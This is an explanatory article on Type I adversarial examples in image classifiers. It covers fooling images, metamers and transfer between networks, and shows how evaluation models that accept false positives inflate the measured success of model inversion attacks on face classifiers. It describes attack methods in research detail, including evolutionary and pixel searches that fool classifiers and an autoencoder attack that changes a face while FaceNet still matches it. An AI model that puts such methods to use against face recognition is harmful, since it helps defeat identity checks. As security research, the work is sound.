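# Type I adversarial examples in image classifiers and how they distort measured attack success

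## What a Type I adversarial example is and how attack success is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Suppose a classifier has learned from photographs to recognize 530 people, labelled by number. It gives "person 12" a probability close to 100% for a computer-made portrait, but a human who compares the portrait with photographs of person 12 sees a different face. The portrait is a Type I adversarial example, which is an image that a classifier puts in a class where it does not belong by human judgement.

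Portraits like this turn up in privacy research on model inversion attacks, which use access to a trained classifier to try to reconstruct what a class in its private training data looks like (here, a person's face). Checking thousands of reconstructions by eye is slow, so researchers usually rely on a second classifier to determine which ones count as successes. If the second classifier makes the same mistake as the first, they count the portrait as a leak of person 12's face. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows a row of such faces. The second classifier gave each intended person a probability between 0.91 and 1.00, but the faces do not look like those people.

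### Two ways for a classifier and a human to disagree

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, define Type I adversarial examples together with their better-known opposite. Here, f is the classifier under attack, and the oracle is the standard of truth about what an image shows, in practice human judgement or a stand-in for it. Both kinds of example are made by changing an image x, on whose class f and the oracle agree, into a new image x′.

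- x′ is a Type I adversarial example if f(x′) = f(x) while oracle(x′) ≠ oracle(x). The image now shows something else, and the classifier's output has stayed the same.
- x′ is a Type II adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x) while oracle(x′) = oracle(x). The image still shows the same thing, and the classifier's output has changed.

A handwritten 3 illustrates the difference between Type I and Type II adversarial examples. Adding faint noise that makes the classifier output 8, while a person still reads a 3, produces a Type II example. Redrawing the strokes until a person reads an 8, while the classifier still outputs 3, produces a Type I example.

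The names come from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a false negative. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, apply the terms to malware detection, where a harmless program that the detector flags is a false positive and a malicious program that the detector misses is a false negative. Most adversarial images in the literature are false negatives. Tang and colleagues point out the problem with guarding only against those. A classifier that labels every image "3" is useless, but it never misses a 3, so no Type II attack on that class can succeed against it.

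The oracle is an idealisation, and it fits faces rather poorly. Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions, and at least three of the four agreed on only 215. The other 85 had no clear human judgment against which to compare a classifier's output.

### Whether the image needs a real starting point

Tang and colleagues require x′ to be made from a real member of the class, but other authors don't. Yuan and colleagues count as a false positive attack any image that no human can recognise but that a network assigns to some class with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced such images from pure random noise, without altering an original. They fed 10,000 noise samples to classifiers of handwritten digits, and one network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of them.

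Faint noise added to a handwritten 8 can make a classifier output 3 while a person still reads an 8. Relative to the starting image, this is a Type II example, because the output changed and the human reading did not, so the classifier missed an 8. Relative to class 3, the same mistake is a false positive, because the classifier labeled something as a 3 that is not one. Tang and colleagues do not count it as a Type I attack, because their attack must start from a 3 and this one started from an 8.

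An inversion attack usually starts from random numbers, and the attacker has never seen a photograph of person 12. Ho and colleagues therefore pair the failed reconstruction with a real photograph of person 12 afterwards. The classifier gives both images the same label and the oracle does not, so the pair meets the Type I condition, and they call failed reconstructions and Type I examples mathematically equivalent. This is correct as a statement about the two conditions, but any image that a classifier wrongly puts in class 3, including the noisy 8, also meets the Type I condition once it is paired with a real 3. The pairing omits the requirement that x′ be generated from x, which Tang and colleagues had made part of the definition.

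The broad sense of "Type I adversarial example", a false positive for the class, suits attack scoring because a wrongly accepted face inflates the success count however it was produced. But this sense also covers ordinary mistakes, such as a classifier assigning a stranger's passport photo to person 12, even though nobody searched for that image. The formal condition does not distinguish such mistakes from images that an optimiser found by exploiting a weakness of the classifier, so telling them apart requires an experiment.

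"Type-I attack" has a different meaning in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which studies the compact numerical codes that face recognition systems store in place of photographs. There, it means matching a reconstructed face against the photograph the code was made from, while "type-II attack" means matching it against another photograph of the same person.

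### The target model and the evaluation model

*The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) uses face recognition as its running example of model inversion. The attacker has full access to a classifier, the target model, and picks a label, say person 12. To recover that person's face, the attacker adjusts an image to make the target model's probability for "person 12" as high as possible.

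Recent attacks do not adjust the pixels directly. They use a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (the latent vector) into a realistic image, and they search over the numbers. The generator learned what faces look like from public photographs, typically of other people. In the general form that Ho and colleagues give, the attack looks for the latent vector w that minimises

−log P_T(y | G(w)) + λ · L_prior(w)

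Here G(w) is the generated image and P_T(y | G(w)) is the probability that the target model T assigns to the chosen label y. The logarithmic term shrinks to zero as that probability approaches 1. L_prior penalizes unrealistic images, and λ sets its weight. The final image is the reconstruction.

The formula has no term for the oracle. The penalty pulls the search towards faces in general, and the other term pulls it towards whatever raises the target model's output for person 12. The attack recovers person 12's real features if they are the easiest way to raise that output, but if another realistic face does equally well, the formula does not favor the right one.

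Zhang and colleagues saw part of this problem, warning that a reconstruction may contain features that "overfit the target network while being semantically meaningless". They therefore scored attacks with a separate classifier, the evaluation model. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that the evaluation model assigns to the chosen label. They required this model to differ from the target model and to perform very well. For faces, they trained a strong recognition network first on a large public collection of celebrities and then on the same people the target model had learned, reaching 96% accuracy on the latter group. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, scored attacks the same way and described the evaluation model as "a proxy for a human observer or an oracle". According to Ho and colleagues, almost all recent work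 on inversion uses this method.

The evaluation model sometimes rejects the target model's false positives, as a proxy for the oracle should. Chen and colleagues attacked a target model trained only on the digits 0 to 4, using a generator trained only on 5 to 9. When they ran the older attack of Zhang and colleagues for the label 0, it tended to produce a 6. The target model assigned these images to class 0 with high probability because it had no label for a 6. The evaluation model, trained on all ten digits, rejected them, and the older attack's accuracy over the private digits was 8%. These false positives therefore did not become false successes, which are reconstructions that the evaluation model accepts and the oracle rejects.

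In the usual face experiments, the evaluation model has no such advantage. It learned to recognise the same people as the target model, and it always outputs one of them. Goodfellow and colleagues mention the traditional remedy, an extra output for inputs that belong to no class, but a classifier built to choose among 530 people does not have one. Its 96% accuracy was measured on real photographs of people on the list, so it does not show how the classifier handles a face belonging to nobody on the list, let alone one that an attacker has optimised.

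### Why two classifiers might make the same mistake

Different networks can make the same errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the most influential explanation. It defines a feature as any function φ that gives each image a number, such as how furry the thing in it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · φ(x) is positive on average, so that it helps to predict the class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. It really does predict the class, but a change too small for people to notice can reverse its relation to the label.

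To show that such features exist in ordinary data, researchers picked a new label for each training image, perturbed the image very slightly until a standard classifier output that label, and stored the image under it. To a human, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. For example, a slightly noisy 8 might be labelled 3. A new network trained on this dataset still classified unmodified test images well, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

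This gives an explanation of transfer, in which an image made to fool one model also fools another. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so an image that exploits those features fools both. An evaluation model trained on the same private photographs of the same people as the target model is close to the worst case for transfer.

Not every adversarial example behaves like this, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish examples that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses specific to one trained copy of a network. They compared ordinary adversarial images with images built not to transfer to other copies of the same network, applying the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training to both.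 The ordinary images kept their false label 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the non-transferring images, most of which went back to the correct label. They also found that very weak perturbations often produce bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploit features of the data.

An inversion attack can change an image by any amount, so if that pattern holds for inversion attacks, their failures should tend to be the kind that transfers. This is an extrapolation, because both papers studied small changes to real photographs, while an inversion attack generates a whole face.

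### What a false-positive rate does to the score

How much all this matters for a published number is a question of arithmetic. Let p be the true success rate, the share of reconstructions that the oracle accepts. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of those that the evaluation model accepts as well. Let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the share that the evaluation model accepts among the reconstructions the oracle rejects. Every accepted reconstruction belongs to one group or the other, so attack accuracy A is

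A = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

If an attack produces 1,000 reconstructions with p = 30% and TPR = 90%, the oracle accepts 300 and the evaluation model passes 270 of those. The other 700 show the wrong person. With an FPR of 1%, the evaluation model also passes 7 of these, so attack accuracy is 27.7%, slightly below the true 30%. With an FPR of 80%, it passes 560 of them, and attack accuracy rises to 83% even though the attack has recovered the same number of faces. About two thirds of the apparent successes are then false.

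Both rates are plausible. Ho and colleagues measured just under 1% on ordinary photographs of strangers and more than 80% on several sets of reconstructions.

The inflated level is only part of the damage. The identity can also be written as A = FPR + p · (TPR − FPR), which shows that the score responds to real success only in proportion to the gap between the two rates. Keep TPR at 90% and double the true success rate:

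| True success rate p | Attack accuracy if FPR = 1% | Attack accuracy if FPR = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.7% | 83% |
| 60% | 54.4% | 86% |

With the higher false-positive rate, an attack that recovers twice as many faces gains three percentage points in attack accuracy. Another attack that recovers no additional faces, but whose failures pass the evaluation model 85% of the time instead of 80%, scores even higher, at 86.5%. If TPR and FPR are equal, attack accuracy does not depend on p, the share of faces recovered.

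The identity also helps compare evaluators. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) reports that a standard evaluation model and one trained on adversarially perturbed images identify the targeted person at different rates in the same reconstructions. Because the images are the same, p is the same, so the difference must come from TPR, FPR or both. The two scores alone do not show which rates differ or which evaluator is closer to the truth.

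In principle, the true success rate p can be calculated from a published score A as p = (A − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), but the division magnifies small errors when the two rates are close. For example, if A is 83% and TPR is 90%, an FPR of 80% gives a true success rate of 30%, while an FPR of 78% gives 42%.

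## Unrecognisable images that classifiers accept with high confidence

Classifiers that make few mistakes on ordinary photographs can still assign high confidence to images that show nothing recognisable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that maximised the probability trained classifiers gave to each class. They had hoped to get recognisable pictures of each class, but mostly got static and abstract patterns, which they called fooling images. The classifiers often gave these images a probability above 99% of belonging to the target class.

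### Searching for a high score

One classifier was LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and gets 0.94% of them wrong. The other was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset and whose top prediction is wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the classifier's output. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for every class. At each step it picks one of these images, alters it at random and runs the new version through the classifier. The new version replaces the current best image for any class in which it scores higher.

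Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently, so the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and mutations alter that network. One mutation then affects many pixels at once, which produces symmetry, repeated motifs and smooth shapes. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used the indirect encoding to breed recognisable pictures by picking the ones they liked. The encoding could therefore produce recognisable objects, so if the search didn't find them, the cause was the scores that guided it.

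On the digits, both encodings reached a median probability of 99.99% within 200 generations. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a network trained on more data would be harder to fool. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. It was much easier to fool with patterns, which reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on the real photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%, so a threshold high enough to reject most of the patterns would also have rejected most of those photographs.

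The researchers also tried gradient ascent, which does use the network's inner workings. It calculates how changing each pixel would affect the probability of the chosen class, then shifts all the pixels to raise that probability. Early inversion attacks on face classifiers searched over pixels in much the same way. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise, gradient ascent reached a probability of 99.99%, but the images were again mostly unrecognisable. When the researchers added a penalty that pulled pixels back towards the average, parts of objects became easier to make out, and the probability fell only slightly, to 98.6% on average. Images can therefore differ a lot in how recognisable they are and still receive a probability near 100%.

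The patterns contain features of the classes they are assigned to. The image for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat a motif, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often dropped a little. To be classified with high confidence, an image apparently needs only the features that distinguish its class from the other 999, and it can contain far more copies of them than any real object has.

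### More search and newer networks

AlexNet's resistance to static depended on how many tries the search was given. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments in *SPOOF* and got a similar median confidence of 25.89% with the original budget, which works out at about 8,000 tries per class. With 50,000 tries per class, the median rose to 99.91%.

They also attacked two later networks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, like AlexNet but much deeper. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them with the kind of network behind language models. To the two evolutionary searches they added a method of their own, SPOOF, which is about as simple as a search can be. It starts from a black image, sets one colour channel of one random pixel to a random value, keeps the change if the probability of the chosen class goes up, and repeats. With 50,000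 tries per class for every method, the median probabilities were:

| Network | Evolved static | Evolved patterns | SPOOF | Pixels changed by SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.91% | 99.15% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.51% | 81.82% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.49% | 92.41% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

The SPOOF images are almost entirely black. The transformer, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with static. At the original budget of 8,000 tries, its median confidence was 95.08%, compared with 28.67% for ResNet-50. Improvements in accuracy had therefore not made the networks harder to fool. All three networks are classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, like those used in inversion research, and even the transformer design dates from 2020. The results therefore don't automatically apply to the large models of 2026 that process both text and images.

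### Adding a class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues found that training networks to recognise fooling images as a separate class did not stop new images from fooling them. They put 6,000 evolved patterns into an eleventh class next to the ten digits and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved patterns against the new network, added 1,000 of those to the eleventh class, and repeated the process until they had trained fifteen networks. The median probability of new fooling images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth, when the eleventh class made up about a quarter of the training data.

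Retraining worked better on ImageNet, where adding 9,000 patterns as a 1,001st class lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures as fooling images. It had at least partly learned to detect the style of the indirect encoding rather than the absence of an object.

The 2025 replication also makes the ImageNet success look less reliable. When Gupta and colleagues retrained AlexNet with a class for fooling images, the median for evolved patterns fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%. They describe their retraining as fine-tuning, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network for ten days, which may explain the difference. Evolved static reached a median of only 2.60% against the retrained ResNet-50 but worked as well as before against the retrained transformer (99.95%). SPOOF still reached medians above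 97% on all three networks, although Gupta and colleagues allowed it three times as many tries as before. An added class can clearly help, but these results give no way to predict which network it will protect against which search.

### Why a class region reaches so far beyond the data

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that these classifiers are discriminative. They learn P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, and training moves the boundaries between classes until the training images fall on the correct sides. Training does not set an outer limit for a class on the side facing away from the other classes. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, the region assigned to "starfish" can be vastly larger than the part that contains images of starfish. An optimiser looking for a high probability can search that whole region, and photographs occupy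 very little of it.

A generative model would also learn P(x), how likely the image is, and could discount confident predictions about unlikely images. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet. Later work found that some generative models give high likelihoods to images from outside their training data, which makes the approach less promising.

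That criticism of generative models appears in Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, which also turns the intuition about class regions into a theorem. A small example has the main idea in it. Suppose that an input consists of just two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that the training data for class A lie around (1, 0) and those for class B around (−1, 0). A linear classifier could learn the scores f_A = x₁ and f_B = −x₁. The standard way to turn scores into probabilities, the softmax function, gives

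P(A | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f_A − f_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−2x₁)

Only the difference between the two scores enters this formula, and the distance to the training data appears nowhere. Now take the point (0.2, 1), which resembles neither class, and move it away from the origin by multiplying both numbers by a factor α:

| Input | f_A − f_B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a typical member of A | 2 | 88.1% |
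| (0.2, 1) | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| (2, 10), with α = 10 | 4 | 98.2% |
| (5, 25), with α = 25 | 10 | 99.995% |

The classifier's confidence is low at the point close to the data and close to 100% at the point 25 times further out in the same direction. Its confidence is also higher at (2, 10) than at a typical member of the class. Confidence approaches 100% far from the data in every direction except exactly along the boundary, where x₁ = 0.

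Many real networks are piecewise linear. A network built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero, divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is linear up to a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. A line that extends outwards forever therefore eventually stays in one region, where the calculation above applies. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost every input x, the probability of some class approaches 1 as α grows. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which should be true of a normally trained network.

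Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying an image by a factor such as 25 can push them outside that range. Hein and colleagues therefore point out that the theorem does not strictly apply to images. To test whether the effect still occurs within the permitted range, they multiplied random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped the values to between 0 and 1. On four networks trained on digits and small photographs, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. The theorem thus suggests a way to make fooling images, although it doesn't guarantee that the method will work.

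The theorem can't be the whole explanation, because it does not cover vision transformers, which are not piecewise linear, and ViT-B/16 was the easiest network to fool with static. The more general point about boundaries also applies to transformers.

Hein and colleagues also proposed training the network to give all classes equal probability on noise images, including the worst image that an optimiser can find near each of them. An optimiser that could push an ordinary network to 100% confidence on noise pushed networks trained this way to only 1% to 16% on average, and accuracy on real images hardly changed. The training helped much less with realistic images that belonged to none of the classifier's classes. A classifier for ten kinds of objects and animals had an average confidence of 76% on photographs from a dataset with other classes, both with and without the training. A digit classifier's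 average confidence on images of handwritten letters was 82% without the training and 75% with it. Failed face reconstructions are much more like these realistic images than like noise.

### Whether people would choose the same label

These images are Type I adversarial examples only if a human would reject their labels, which Nguyen and colleagues took as evident from looking at them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested this by showing 48 of the evolved patterns to 200 people online. Participants were told that a machine had named each image and were asked which of two labels it had chosen. The other label was drawn at random from those of the remaining 47 images. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In another version, participants saw all 48 labels at once and were asked only "What is this?", and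 90% of them matched the machine more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) object to that last way of counting in their reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* With 48 labels, guessing gives one match in 48 images on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine. By this measure, participants guessing at random would show about 45% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average and found that participants had matched the machine on 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 people in the two versions with 48 labels had matched it on half of the images.

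The remaining agreement varied widely between images. The pattern for "chain-link fence" does look like a chain-link fence, while agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. Images between these extremes had some feature that narrows down the options, such as a glowing orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano". "Volcano" is a sensible guess against random alternatives. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also contain an orange glow. Agreement fell to 28.5% over ten images with such competing labels, with chance at 25%. Agreement was at chance for new static images they made with a gradient method, and no single image did significantly better.

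The reply shows convincingly how weak the agreement is, but in both papers participants answered a slightly different question from the one that defines a Type I example. They had to choose a label and could not answer that the image showed none of the things on the list. Zhou and Firestone themselves note that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and they doubt that their participants truly recognised most of the images. Someone who picks "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob could still say no if asked whether the picture shows a bagel. So most of the fooling images are probably Type I examples, and the chain-link fence is not.

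Classifiers with a fixed list of labels, including the usual evaluation models, are in the same position as these participants.

### Whether other networks accept the same images

Whether a second network would also accept the image matters a great deal for attack scoring. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns against one network and tested them on another. When the two had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same top label to 64.4% of the ImageNet patterns and 46.0% of the digit patterns. They agreed, both with more than 99% confidence, on only 6.1% of the ImageNet patterns and 27.3% of the digit patterns. Agreement was lower between different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the patterns evolved against GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet.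 With 1,000 possible labels, even 17% is far more than chance would produce, but most of the patterns did not carry over between designs.

Searching against several networks at once works better than searching against one. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns against the average output of three different networks. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image to which the networks assigned that class with an average probability of at least 90%. An inversion attacker normally has no access to the evaluation model, so the single-network figures are more comparable to an inversion attack.

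In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of a metamer to neural networks. In vision science, a metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another one but looks the same to an observer. A model metamer is the equivalent for a network. To make one, the researchers recorded a photograph's activations at one stage of the network, then adjusted white noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations there. Every later stage then matches closely too, and the researchers kept only metamers that the network gave the same label as the photograph. The metamer and the photograph meet the condition for a Type I example if people don't see the same thing in both.

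Participants assigned each image to one of 16 categories. They usually recognised metamers made at early stages, but their accuracy fell steadily for metamers from later stages, to nearly chance level at the last ones. Feather and colleagues found this in all ten standard networks they tried first, five of which were trained on larger datasets than ImageNet, and in networks trained without labels. Metamers of adversarially trained networks (those trained on images perturbed to fool them) were easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs.

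Feather and colleagues showed the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50 to 28 other models, which also generally failed to label them correctly. Across all the networks and stages, other models tended to recognise the same metamers that people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the gap between networks and people comes from quirks of individual networks. This supports checking one classifier with another, because a second classifier with different quirks should reject most of the images that only the first accepts.

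But that correlation holds for metamers that were not selected to fool several networks. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on these images more than 90% of the time. When people chose between the networks' label and three others that fitted the same superficial features, they agreed with a network only about 10% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. Agreement between networks is therefore decent evidence about a typical metamer but very poor evidence about an image that exploits what the networks have in common. Whether a failed reconstruction is more like a typical metamer or one of these fooling images will depend on how much the target model and the evaluation model share.

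Whether metamers are recognisable may also depend on the type of network. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made metamers for several networks at once by switching between them every few steps, expecting this to cancel out the quirks of each. This worked with four convolutional networks, where even metamers from late stages were recognisable, but not with four transformers. Four adversarially trained transformers produced metamers that looked natural but scored low on recognisability, so they were closer to realistic images of the wrong subject than to noise. However, Lukas and colleagues measured recognisability with other classifiers, not people, so their scores rest on the same assumption as attack accuracy does.

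## Changing a digit or a face while the classifier's answer stays the same

Most fooling images look like static or abstract patterns, but Tang and colleagues set out to make false positives that look like ordinary pictures. They turned a digit into a clean image of another digit, and a man's face into a woman's, without changing the answer of the classifier under attack.

### Missing and unnecessary features

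Tang and colleagues attribute both types of attack to a mismatch between the features the classifier uses and those the oracle uses. A Type I attack changes missing features, meaning those that affect the oracle's answer but not the classifier's. A Type II attack changes unnecessary features, which affect the classifier's answer but not the oracle's.

In a toy case with three features, like the one Tang and colleagues use, the oracle answers "yes" when a + b is above 1, while the classifier answers "yes" when a + c is above 1. The classifier is therefore missing feature b and uses an unnecessary feature, c.

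| Image | a | b | c | Oracle (a + b) | Classifier (a + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6, yes | 1.6, yes |
| Type I example | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, no | 1.6, yes |
| Type II example | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6, yes | 0.8, no |

If b and c always have the same value in the training data, the classifier gets every training image right without using b, and nothing in the training pushes it to use b.

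The word "unnecessary" is slightly misleading, because these features can include the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which a classifier may need to be accurate.

### Ten dimensions that the network cannot see

Tang and colleagues also give a geometric example, in which a network must classify a point as lying on the inner or the outer of two concentric spheres, with radii 0.8 and 1.0, in n = 100 dimensions. The right answer depends only on the radius, whose square is the sum of all 100 squared coordinates. The network has h = 90 hidden units, and each computes a weighted sum of the inputs.

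Ninety sums cannot uniquely determine 100 numbers. A point can always move in at least ten independent directions without changing any of the sums, so the output stays the same too. If we rotate the axes so that these directions become the last ten coordinates, changing those coordinates has no effect on the network's output.

A typical point on the inner sphere has a squared radius of 0.64, of which 0.576 comes from the 90 visible coordinates and 0.064 from the ten invisible ones. To move the point to the outer sphere without changing the visible coordinates, the squares of the invisible ones must sum to 1 − 0.576 = 0.424, so each coordinate is about 0.206 if they are equal. The network's output stays exactly the same because it depends only on the visible coordinates.

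Tang and colleagues set the ten coordinates to about 0.19 instead. This gives a radius of 1.0 only if all ten were zero before, since 0.64 + 10 × 0.036 = 1. For a typical point, the squared radius is 0.576 + 0.36 = 0.936, so the radius is about 0.97. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the invisible coordinates can take any value.

The example is worrying because such a network can be very accurate. Suppose it answers "inner" whenever the visible coordinates contribute less than 0.65 to the squared radius. It is then right about every point on the inner sphere, where the squared radius is only 0.64, and wrong about roughly one in 70,000 random points on the outer sphere. It would probably make no errors on an ordinary test set, yet an attacker could move any inner point to the outer sphere without changing the network's answer.

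The first classifier that Tang and colleagues attacked has the same weakness in a more extreme form. It is a small network that classifies digit images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels using a single layer of 128 hidden units, so an image can change along at least 656 independent directions without affecting the output. None of these directions necessarily leads from a 4 to a 5, because pixel values have limits and most directions produce images that don't look like digits. Finding a clean 5 requires a search restricted to images of digits.

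### How the attack finds the new image

The search relies on a supervised variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into an image. "Variational" means that training also makes the latent vectors follow a standard bell curve, so nearby vectors tend to give similar, plausible images. "Supervised" means that a small classifier simultaneously learns to predict the label from the latent vector. This classifier belongs to the attacker and stands in for the oracle during the search.

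Tang and colleagues then train a discriminator to tell latent vectors of real images from random ones. They need it because the attacker's classifier is also a network, and is reliable only near its training data. Without the discriminator, the search could fool that classifier too, and end at a vector that it labels "5" but that decodes to a smudge.

To turn a 4 into a 5, the attack encodes the 4 and then adjusts its latent vector w step by step to minimise

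L_new(w) + k · L_old(G(w)) + α · (1 − D(w)) + γ · ‖w‖

L_new is small when the attacker's classifier assigns w to the new class (5). G(w) is the decoded image, and L_old is small when the classifier under attack still assigns that image to the old class (4). D(w) is the discriminator's score for how much w resembles the latent vector of a real image, and the last term keeps w from growing too large. Inversion attacks search latent vectors in a similar way, but their formula has no term that favors the wrong class.

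The two main goals conflict, and the weight k settles which one comes first. After each step, k changes in proportion to

β · L_old − L_new + max(L_old − target, 0)

and it can never fall below zero or exceed a small maximum. For digits, β is 0.001 and the target is 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of 99% for the old class. At the start, the attacker's classifier might give "5" a probability of 1%, so that L_new is 4.6, while L_old is close to zero. The expression is strongly negative and k stays at zero, so the attack simply redraws the digit and ignores the classifier under attack. Later, L_new might be down to 0.01 while the classifier's probability for "4" has fallen to 10%, which makes L_old 2.3. The expression is now about +2.3, k grows, and the search starts looking for a way of drawing the 5 that the classifier still reads as a 4.

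In the digit experiment, the attacked network misclassified 2.73% of test digits and the attacker's classifier misclassified 1.36%. In the example that Tang and colleagues trace in detail, the network's confidence in "4" dropped as the strokes changed, then recovered to 99.41% for a final image that shows a 5.

### Faces that FaceNet accepts as the same person

FaceNet, a face recognition network from Google, turns each photograph into a vector and treats two photographs as the same person if the distance between their vectors is below a threshold. Because FaceNet has no fixed list of people, Tang and colleagues replaced L_old with this distance. They trained their autoencoder on celebrity photographs labelled by gender, and the attack changed the gender of a face while keeping its vector close to the original's.

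They tried this on 1,000 photographs. An attempt succeeded if FaceNet put the old and new faces within a distance of 1.242 and the new picture was recognisably a face that appeared to be of the other gender. Thirty annotators judged the last two conditions, and the average success rate was 69.8%. The attacker's classifier only had to recognise gender, which it did with 94.9% accuracy, whereas FaceNet correctly decided whether two photographs showed the same person 99.05% of the time on a standard test. An attacker can apparently use a weak model to fool a much stronger one, provided that the weak model has learned something that has little effect on the stronger one's output.

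I would not read the 69.8% as the share of faces on which FaceNet was wrong, though.

The annotators judged gender, not identity, on the assumption that two faces of different genders must belong to different people. That assumption is reasonable for two unrelated photographs but poor when one is an edited version of the other. Tang and colleagues note that their autoencoder changes as little as it can, often leaving hair colour, expression and the direction of the face alone. Someone who saw both pictures might well think they showed the same person with different make-up, or a brother and sister. A good face recogniser should ignore make-up, so some of FaceNet's "errors" may be defensible. Asking the annotators whether the two pictures showed the same person would have settled this.

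Tang and colleagues also changed the gender of faces with k fixed at zero, so that FaceNet had no influence on the result. They do not report FaceNet distances for those pictures, so the experiment cannot serve as a control. If FaceNet accepted many of them anyway, the search would explain less of the attack's success.

The threshold of 1.242 adds some uncertainty because it comes from Google's work on the original FaceNet, while Tang and colleagues used a public reimplementation by David Sandberg. Google released neither its trained network nor the training data, and Sandberg's version is the closest open-source one according to Idiap's *Resnet V1 trained by David Sandberg*. A stricter threshold might suit the reimplementation better, but a slightly stricter one might not change the results much because the attack aimed for a distance of 1.00.

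Tang and colleagues also tested a version without gender labels, using StyleGAN, which generates sharp faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels. This version changes the latent vector substantially while keeping FaceNet's output nearly the same. In the six examples they show, the FaceNet distances are between 0.63 and 1.05, and the faces change a great deal. But the method uses a change in the latent vector as a proxy for a change of person, and no annotators checked the results.

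### Defences against faint noise

If Type I and Type II examples exploit different features, a defence against one should do little against the other. Tang and colleagues tested this with feature squeezing, a detector that simplifies an image and flags it if the classifier's output changes by more than a threshold. For digits, it reduced every pixel to black or white and smoothed the image slightly. Simplifying an image usually removes faint noise, so the output for a Type II example usually changes a lot.

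They applied the detector to 500 test digits and to adversarial examples made from them, including Type II examples from four standard attacks:

| Threshold | Clean images flagged | Type I flagged | Type II flagged (range over four attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23.4% | 30.6% | 87.0–99.8% |
| 0.61 | 10.2% | 12.2% | 77.6–98.0% |
| 0.94 | 5.0% | 7.6% | 72.6–90.2% |

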